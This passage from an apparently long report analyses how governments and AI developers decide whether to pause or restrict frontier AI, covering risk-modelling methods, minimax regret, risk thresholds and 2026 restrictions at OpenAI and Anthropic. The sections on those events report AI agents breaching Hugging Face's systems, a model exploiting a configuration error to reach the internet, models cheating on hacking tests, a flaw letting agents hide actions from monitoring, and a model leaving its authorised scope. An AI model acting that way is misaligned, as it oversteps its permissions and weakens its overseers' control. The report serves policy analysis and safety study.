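Delta indices showed that all four factors contributed to the uncertainty in total risk to a similar extent, so better data on just one, such as the number of attackers, would leave most of the uncertainty in place. But the indices measure each factor's influence on the dollar figure. The models don't include a decision, such as whether to release an AI system, so the indices can't show which factor would reverse one.

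Whether the estimates came from human or simulated experts mattered as much as anything inside the model. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave similar estimates to the human experts for the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think comparisons between scenarios may help defenders set priorities.

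### When the risk and the effect are linked

All these tests can go wrong if they treat connected inputs as independent. For example, the restriction might halve the risk if any of the four less worried experts is right, but do nothing if the expert who puts the risk at 40% is right, because extra time for research wouldn't help in that case.

| Risk without the restriction | Share removed | Reduction (percentage points) |
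|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | one half | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | one half | 0.25 |
| 2% | one half | 1 |
| 10% | one half | 5 |
| 40% | none | 0 |
| Average | 40% | 1.26 |

The average reduction is 1.26 percentage points. An analyst who instead multiplies the mean risk (10.52%) by the mean effect (40%) gets 4.2 points. At a cost of 30 units, the restriction has to remove 3 points to be worthwhile, so the analyst would wrongly support it.

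The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far the two inputs rise and fall together. Here the covariance is about −2.95 points, because the restriction fails where the risk is highest. Multiplying the averages can also understate the reduction. If the restriction halves the risk under the 40% theory and does nothing under the others, the true reduction is 4 points, but multiplying the averages gives only 1.05.

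A simulation that draws the risk and the effect separately will converge on the wrong answer, 4.2 points, and extra draws will only make it look more precise. The cyber models avoid part of this problem by taking every factor in each run from the same expert. If an expert expects both more attackers and more damage per attack, the simulation uses both beliefs in the same run.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, warn that simple ways of combining the parts of a safety argument often assume without good reason that the parts are independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recommend considering Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend on which, but experts find it difficult to put numbers on those dependencies. For a decision about a pause, a simpler precaution is to ask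 each expert to estimate the risk both with and without the restriction, then average the differences.

### Changing the model itself

Changing a model's inputs can't reveal what is missing from the model. The cyber models assume that defenders do not improve their defences in response to AI and that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. Running more simulations with these models can't show what would happen if those assumptions are wrong.

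Gan shows how much one such assumption can matter. The danger in the paper's scenario comes from both countries' AI programmes, so the analysis has to specify what happens to the slower programme once the faster one finishes. In the baseline, the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. Alternatively, the slower country continues until it finishes too. Gan describes the baseline as an assumption that the model does not establish.

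| Policy | Catastrophe risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader alone obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

A pause by the leader alone removes 51 percentage points of risk under one assumption about the follower and about 5 under the other. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, the pause reduces the expected loss by roughly 510 units under the first assumption and 50 under the second. A government that accepted the rest of the scenario would therefore pause under either assumption if pausing itself caused a loss of 30 units, because the initial risk is so high. If pausing caused a loss of 100 units, the government would pause only under the first assumption.

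Whatever the cost, the conclusion about the risk ceiling depends on whether the leader has a rival. The ceiling slows the leader whenever the estimated monthly danger would otherwise exceed a limit. Without a rival, it would reduce the risk from 75% to 65%. But most of the delay comes late, when AI is already very capable, which gives a racing follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage. With such a follower, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97% under the baseline assumption.

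The follower's own safety work also matters. When both countries run to completion and the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, the leader's pause barely helps. If the follower learns just as fast, the pause cuts the risk from 94% to 62%. If it learns half as fast but also adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the risk falls from 94% to 47%. A government considering a pause on its own might therefore gain a lot by sharing its safety research with its rival. All of these probabilities come from an illustrative scenario, so the differences between them are much more informative than the values themselves.

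When analysts change a model's structure, they should try to keep its initial risk the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) tests the timing of a pause under ten versions of how safety research works. For one version, in which the research achieves nothing, the paper rescales the dangers so that full-speed development still carries a 75% risk. Any difference in the effect of a pause then comes from the change in safety research.

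*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 different models of the climate and economy from published components, and tested policies designed for each model against a range of possible futures. Research on AI pauses has nothing comparable, partly because there are so few complete models to draw on.

### The value of finding out

Once an analyst knows which assumptions could reverse the decision, the government can consider whether to investigate them before deciding. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) defines the value of information as the expected result of choosing after the research, minus the expected result of choosing now. If the research would settle the question completely, this difference is called the value of perfect information.

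If restriction costs 10 units, a government that must act now would restrict AI, for an expected gain of 21.04 − 10 = 11.04 units. A government that knew which expert was right would restrict only if that expert was the one who says 10% or the one who says 40%. It would gain 10 units in the first case and 70 in the second. Each case has a probability of one fifth, so the expected gain is 16 units. Learning which expert is right is therefore worth 16 − 11.04, or about 5 units.

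At a cost of 30 units, the information is worth 10 units because it gives a one in five chance of gaining 50. This is the same value as the delay before release in the earlier example.

The value of the research is greatest, at nearly 12 units, when the restriction costs about 21 units and the two choices are equally good on average. It falls to zero when the restriction costs less than 0.2 units or more than 80, where all five experts agree. These figures assume that the government loses nothing by waiting. If AI development is dangerous in the meantime, the government has to subtract the expected harm from the value of the research.

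Real research is seldom conclusive. Suppose a study tests whether the 40% theory is true and gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result, which has a 32% chance, would raise the mean risk to 21.6%. A negative result would lower it to 5.3%. If restricting AI costs 30 units, the government would do so only after a positive result, and the study is worth about 4 units. If it costs 10, the government would restrict AI after either result, so the study is worth nothing, even though it could halve or double the mean risk.

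The two possible results average out to the original 10.5%, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter explain why this must always be so. Someone who expects research to lower their estimate should lower it now. A developer who opposes a restriction because further study will probably show a smaller risk is claiming that the present estimate is too high, and should have to defend that claim directly.

### Deciding without weights

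All the averages above depend on the weights the government gives each expert. If it can't defend any particular weights, it can look for a choice that does reasonably well whichever expert is right.

Minmax regret, also called minimax regret, is one such rule. It compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the rule as attractive because it limits the largest possible shortfall, or regret.

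In the five-expert case, each expert's theory can be treated as a state. If restricting AI costs 30 units, a government's largest regret is 29.8 units if it restricts, which occurs when the expert who says 0.1% is right, and 50 units if it does not, which occurs when the expert who says 40% is right. Minimax regret therefore supports the restriction, but the mean does not. At a cost of 10 units, the largest regret is 9.8 units with the restriction and 70 without it, and both rules support the restriction.

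The rule still uses weights in effect. Only the highest and lowest estimates affect the answer, and the government acts as though each had a weight of one half. It would restrict AI at any cost below about 40 units. If the most worried expert had said 25% instead of 40%, the limit would be 25 units, and the government would no longer restrict AI at a cost of 30.

The choice of states matters even more. When the two states were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the same rule supported the restriction up to a cost of 500 units. The climate study with 100 models used the approach that corresponds to a limit of 40 units. It averaged over uncertain quantities within each model and used minimax regret only to choose between models, where it found no agreement on probabilities. That division seems sensible, but people still have to judge which uncertainties can be given defensible probabilities.

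*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, says that the maxmin rule, which compares only the worst results, is often too cautious. According to the review, researchers still most often handle deep uncertainty with ordinary sensitivity analysis, trying other models and values to see whether the conclusion holds.

Robust decision making, a method associated with Robert Lempert of the research organisation RAND, extends this into a way of designing policies. Lempert (2020) says analysts traditionally predict future conditions, choose the best action, and then ask how sensitive that choice is. He says this works well when uncertainty is limited. Under deep uncertainty, people can argue indefinitely about the prediction. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that searching for predictions can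 then be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

In robust decision making, analysts start with proposed policies and run a model many times, thousands to millions by Lempert's description, to see how each policy performs across many possible futures. They then look for the conditions in which a policy does badly, a step called scenario discovery. According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, statistical learning algorithms do this search, and analysts use the results to redesign the policy and test it again.

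The restriction fails in 23 of the 81 combinations, and in 14 of those 23 it costs 30 units and a catastrophe costs no more than 1,000. A government might therefore look for a cheaper version, perhaps with an earlier end date or exemptions for medical research. It could also consider acting in stages. If research costing 5 units could establish which expert was right before any release, doing the research and then choosing would have a largest regret of 5 units, compared with 29.8 for restricting immediately. This advantage would shrink if the research were less reliable.

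Robust decision making does not always identify a single best policy. If one policy fails when the risk is high and another fails when it is low, someone still has to decide which failure to worry about. The method makes that decision easier. At a cost of 30 units, people don't have to agree on exactly how much weight to give each theory, only on whether to give the 40% theory more than about 32%.

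*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says it is largely untested whether such methods suit frontier AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They considered four threats, including loss of control over AI and AI-assisted biological attacks, and varied three features of each, such as whether the harm was intended. They then rated how useful different government powers would be in each scenario, without saying how likely any scenario was.

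Most of the decision rules in the pilot ranked the powers in nearly the same order, with the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries near the top. The main exception was a rule that counted only powers able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing AI systems already in use. The researchers have little confidence in the ranking because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 powers and they did the ratings themselves. If the ranking holds up, a government could start preparing before deciding how cautious to be. Preparation also has fewer opponents than a pause. Different rules are more likely to agree on measures that help in many futures and do little harm in the rest.

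### How testing can mislead

A sensitivity test covers only the ranges it is given, and people tend to make those ranges too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when people state a range that should contain the truth 98% of the time, it typically misses 20–45% of the time. Experience does not always help. In nearly 400 forecasts of American energy demand in 1990, the later forecasts were generally more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the stated ranges. Weather forecasters do much better because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results, an advantage that nobody forecasting an AI catastrophe has.

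Using too narrow a range of estimates can make research appear to have no value. Suppose an analyst drops the highest and lowest of the five estimates as outliers. At a cost of 30 units, none of the remaining three experts supports the restriction, so the calculated value of learning who is right falls from 10 units to zero. At a cost of 10, the trimmed mean of 4.2% also reverses the decision. Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that overconfidence usually lowers the apparent value of information in risk problems, but not always. For example, if an action works only when an unknown quantity falls within a certain band, very wide uncertainty makes the action unlikely to succeed, and research is unlikely to change that.

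The ranges experts give can also distort a mean. In two of the nine cyber scenarios, current AI appeared to lower the expected loss. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. This removed some of the very high values that had raised the mean.

Varying one expert's estimate at a time does not test what happens if all five are wrong in the same direction, perhaps because they read the same papers. At a cost of 10 units, the decision flips if every estimate is more than 2.1 times too high. At a cost of 30, it flips if every estimate is at least 30% too low. The simulated cyber experts agreed with one another more than the human ones did, but the same language model produced all of their answers, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. A better test would compare groups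 with different training and sources of information.

Finally, people can choose tests that protect a conclusion they already hold. A supporter of the restriction could report that it survives halving or doubling each input separately, but omit the combinations that defeat it. An opponent could test every reason a pause might fail without testing whether the catastrophic loss might be larger. The bias need not be deliberate. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used to plan for national emergencies involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat.

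Publishing the flip values makes selective testing harder, because readers can compare those values with their own beliefs. A government could also set the list of tests before anyone sees the results and let opponents of its preferred option add some of their own. In the five-expert case, someone who opposed the restriction at a cost of 10 units would want to test halving two inputs at once, which reverses the decision. Someone who supported it at a cost of 30 would ask to test a higher catastrophic loss, which also reverses the decision.

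## How actual decisions to restrict frontier AI were made

OpenAI and the US government both restricted frontier AI models in 2026, and neither published a probability of catastrophe to justify its decision. OpenAI acted on test results and security incidents, and the government did not explain its concerns in detail. Outsiders can't tell whether either had a mean or a tail quantile in mind, but they can usually find out what prompted a decision and who had to prove what.

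### OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites several days of internal tests and expert assessments as the reasons. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

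Under the framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The definition covers only what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to use it this way or how much harm would follow.

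OpenAI only had to believe that the evidence did not exclude these abilities, not that Astra probably had them. This works like an upper-bound test, in which a company acts if the highest plausible level of capability is above a threshold. But OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be to rule an ability out. A company that requires 99% confidence will say "cannot rule out" much more often than one that requires 80%, and outsiders can't tell which standard a company is using.

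An upper bound on capability is also very different from a tail quantile of the catastrophe probability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, which would bring a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that the model is otherwise harmless. The developer can't rule the capability out, so it has to act. But the 95th percentile of the catastrophe probability is only 1%, well below the break-even risk of 5% in the five-expert case. The two criteria can also disagree the other way. If tests showed convincingly that the model lacked the capability, the developer could carry on, while a government worried about other routes to catastrophe might still put the 95th percentile at 40%.

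By 1 September, OpenAI was convinced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. Although the danger was now more certain, OpenAI was preparing to release the model because it believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI uses that standard to decide whether to release a Critical model, and it attached no number to it.

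The numbers OpenAI did publish are test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models faced extremely hard hacking tasks and had a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

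These are large improvements, but the strength of the evidence for the second one depends on the number of tests. If a model never misbehaves in 100 independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 tests without misbehavior, the limit is 0.3%. To get from such rates to a probability of severe harm, OpenAI would also need to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model and how often its other safeguards will stop them.

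### Pauses in training

OpenAI had already stopped some training before it designated Astra as Critical. In July, its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the company's slowdown to this incident and the early results from Astra. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

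OpenAI stopped work to fix the weaknesses that the incident had exposed. This does not resemble a decision based on a mean or an upper bound. A government could reach the same decision by calculating that the incident had raised its estimate of the risk, but OpenAI published no such calculation.

OpenAI did adopt a more explicit rule for individual alarms. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on continuing, which makes sense when a pause does little harm. If an unnecessary pause does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a real breach does 1,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. The same burden of proof would be much harder to justify for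 a pause of the whole industry.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the new restrictions and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangements, including offline environments for training and testing. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a pilot review. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

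OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). "Reliably" implies that some rate of failure would be acceptable. Outsiders would need to know that rate to judge whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra to the same standard as the original Astra.

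Anthropic made narrower changes. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks.

By then, Anthropic had weakened its written policy on larger pauses. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the February version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that pauses alone removes less of the risk than one whose rivals pause too. But if every developer adopted the same condition and none had a significant lead, none would pause, however high the risk.

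### The US directive of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

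The government gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern. Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. If that was the trigger, the government may have reasoned from the worst someone could do with the model. But this account comes from the restricted company, and officials did not say what rule they used, so calling the decision an upper-bound test would be a guess.

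Other motives are also possible. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) describes a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. This history does not show that the June directive was a punishment, but without published reasons, nobody outside the government can rule that out.

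Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the government imposed the controls with little or no justification. It also reports that Emil Michael, a senior official, said the government would probably impose them again on a company that does not "cooperate". A company's cooperation may affect how much officials trust its safeguards, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are.

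The government may have had good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a jailbreak would help attackers. But it could still have said what kind of harm it feared, how likely it thought that harm was, and what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction.

Some of the government's other interventions are harder to classify. An executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day review of new models that gives the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with each customer approved individually (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official denied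 that the administration approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October the administration had not published the framework behind it.

### When experts expect a government to restrict a release

Experts in LEAP's ninth wave forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed two days before the June directive. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

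Participants who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also thought powers due to take effect in August 2026 under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act could provide the first opportunity for a restriction. Those who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

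Events that summer gave both groups some support. OpenAI restricted its own models, while the US government became more willing to intervene. But if officials ask a company to delay a release and it agrees, there may never be a formal restriction to count. The forecast could therefore be accurate about formal restrictions even if governments start influencing releases earlier than the date it gives.

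### What the written standards require

The most detailed written standard for AI is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the Code requires developers to set risk acceptance criteria, which define how much risk is acceptable, and to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for possible improvements to a model after testing, capabilities that the tests miss, and safeguards that people might get around.

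The Code lets developers express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A developer may answer "moderate" or give a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. This flexibility is understandable because some risks are hard to quantify, but it leaves the choice of statistic to the developer.

A regulator who adds a safety margin still has to choose which statistic to compare with the limit. Suppose the limit in the five-expert case is 15%, and the regulator halves it to 7.5% to create a margin. The experts' median of 2% is below both limits and their 95th percentile of 40% is above both, so the margin changes the decision only if the regulator uses the mean of 10.5%.

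American standards are less specific. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) says the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, though states including California, New York, Colorado and Texas have passed risk-based ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law specifies the size of the harm but not how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as material.

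In September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes commitments to find and manage risks through internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside audits and board oversight. An auditor could confirm that a company has followed these procedures without knowing how much risk the company is prepared to accept.

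### Proposals for numerical limits

Older industries often have numerical limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, a common approach is to require further safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

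The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. A Dutch nuclear rule allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and divides this by 100 each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Applied to the death of a tenth of humanity, the rule would set a limit of about one in 640 billion billion a year. No expert could show that AI meets such a limit, so the rule would amount to a ban.

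Koessler and colleagues therefore don't recommend simply copying a number. A threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. To set it, a regulator would have to weigh the harms against the benefits, decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and choose between more false alarms and more missed dangers. The researchers suggest a larger margin of safety for severe or irreversible harm, but don't tie that margin to a percentile.

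They also think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They recommend using a risk threshold to work out which capabilities are dangerous, and then basing most decisions on tests for those capabilities.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a limit on risk becomes a limit on capability. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 0.1% chance that a model causes a particular disaster. If the model has a certain hacking ability, there is a 10% chance that a criminal group tries to use it, a 20% chance that the safeguards fail and a 25% chance that the attack then causes the disaster. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, so the developer can't release a model with this ability unless it cuts the safeguards' failure rate to 4% or less.

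Now suppose the developer has new safeguards. They probably fail 2% of the time, but attackers have a one in ten chance of finding a general way round them, which would raise the failure rate to 50%. The regulator has to decide which failure rate to use.

| Statistic used for the failure rate | Failure rate | Chance of disaster | Within the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 0.05% | Yes |
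| Mean | 6.8% | 0.17% | No |
| 95th percentile | 50% | 1.25% | No |

A capability threshold based on a risk limit therefore still depends on a choice of statistic, even if the published policy mentions only capabilities.

Experts have not settled how to set such limits. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should allow for uncertainty, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. None of the statements covered whether to compare a mean or a high percentile with the limit. Schuett and colleagues warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and some participants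 doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool.

### Capability triggers or probability estimates

The best argument for capability triggers is that evaluators can test whether a model meets them and repeat one another's tests, which nobody can do for an overall probability of catastrophe. Tests can also lead to fast decisions. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it, whereas a panel of experts might have argued for months about whether the risk was closer to 0.1% or 40%.

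A company that can go ahead only when its own risk estimate is below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. They also suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the final result. Companies can also skew capability tests by choosing easy ones or making little effort to bring out a model's full abilities, but outsiders with access to the model can repeat the tests.

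The case against relying on capabilities is that they measure only part of the risk. A model with excellent hacking skills may be fairly safe if few people can use it and its likely targets have strong defences, while a weaker model that anyone can download may be more dangerous. Koessler and colleagues say companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it is to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. Thresholds for different capabilities may also allow very different levels of risk. Without realising it, a company might tolerate a 1% chance of disaster from hacking but only a 0.01% chance from biological weapons.

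Thresholds can also be too lax. OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical when its agents compromised Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only to Critical models would not have prevented the incident. The agents did the harm with abilities below the threshold. OpenAI's later tests of whether its models stay within their limits address this kind of behavior more directly.

Finally, a trigger doesn't specify how much safety is enough once a model has crossed it. After Astra crossed the highest cyber threshold, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for release. That meant estimating the risk, which the capability test had only postponed.

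Capability tests are better for deciding when to stop and look more closely, because they are quick and others can check them. Whether to continue afterwards depends on the remaining risk, and a rough range for that risk, with stated assumptions, would be more informative than the word "sufficiently".

### Questions to ask about a published decision

A reader can learn a lot from a published decision by checking whether it answers the following questions.

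1. **What set it off, and has anyone else seen the evidence?** OpenAI described its tests of Astra in some detail. The US government left Anthropic to explain what it thought had prompted the June directive.

2. **What exactly does the number measure?** A 30% chance that a model has a capability, a 30% failure rate in a test and a 30% chance of catastrophe are entirely different claims. A forecast also needs a time period and a definition of the harm.

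3. **Is it a mean, a median or an upper bound?** If the decision rests on "cannot rule out", the reader should ask how confident the company would have to be to rule something out.

4. **What is the comparison?** Many developers report only how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. If each of ten models adds half a percentage point to the risk from the one before, every step looks small, but the total has risen by five points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that risk could build up unnoticed in this way.

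5. **Does the decision consider all the risks together?** American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers, and later replaced these limits with a combined one of 1 in 10,000. AI developers usually judge hacking, biological weapons and loss of control separately, and often don't state a limit for the total.

6. **How much risk does the restriction remove, and at what cost?** OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activities it monitors. It said that its stricter security had caused great cost and delay to research, but gave no figure, and it did not estimate how much the risk had fallen.

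7. **What would end the restriction, and who decides?** A fixed date, a test that outsiders can repeat and a company's own satisfaction with its safeguards offer very different levels of assurance.

8. **What do the decision-makers admit they don't understand?** Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that the person responsible should sign a statement of what they understand, what they do not and whether the gaps matter. They would also have to show that any simplifications are accurate enough for the decision. The proposal is at an early stage, and its developers have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding without yet trying them on anyone. But a decision-maker who can't explain why a safeguard should work, or what evidence would show that it doesn't, has a weak basis for calling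 the remaining risk acceptable.
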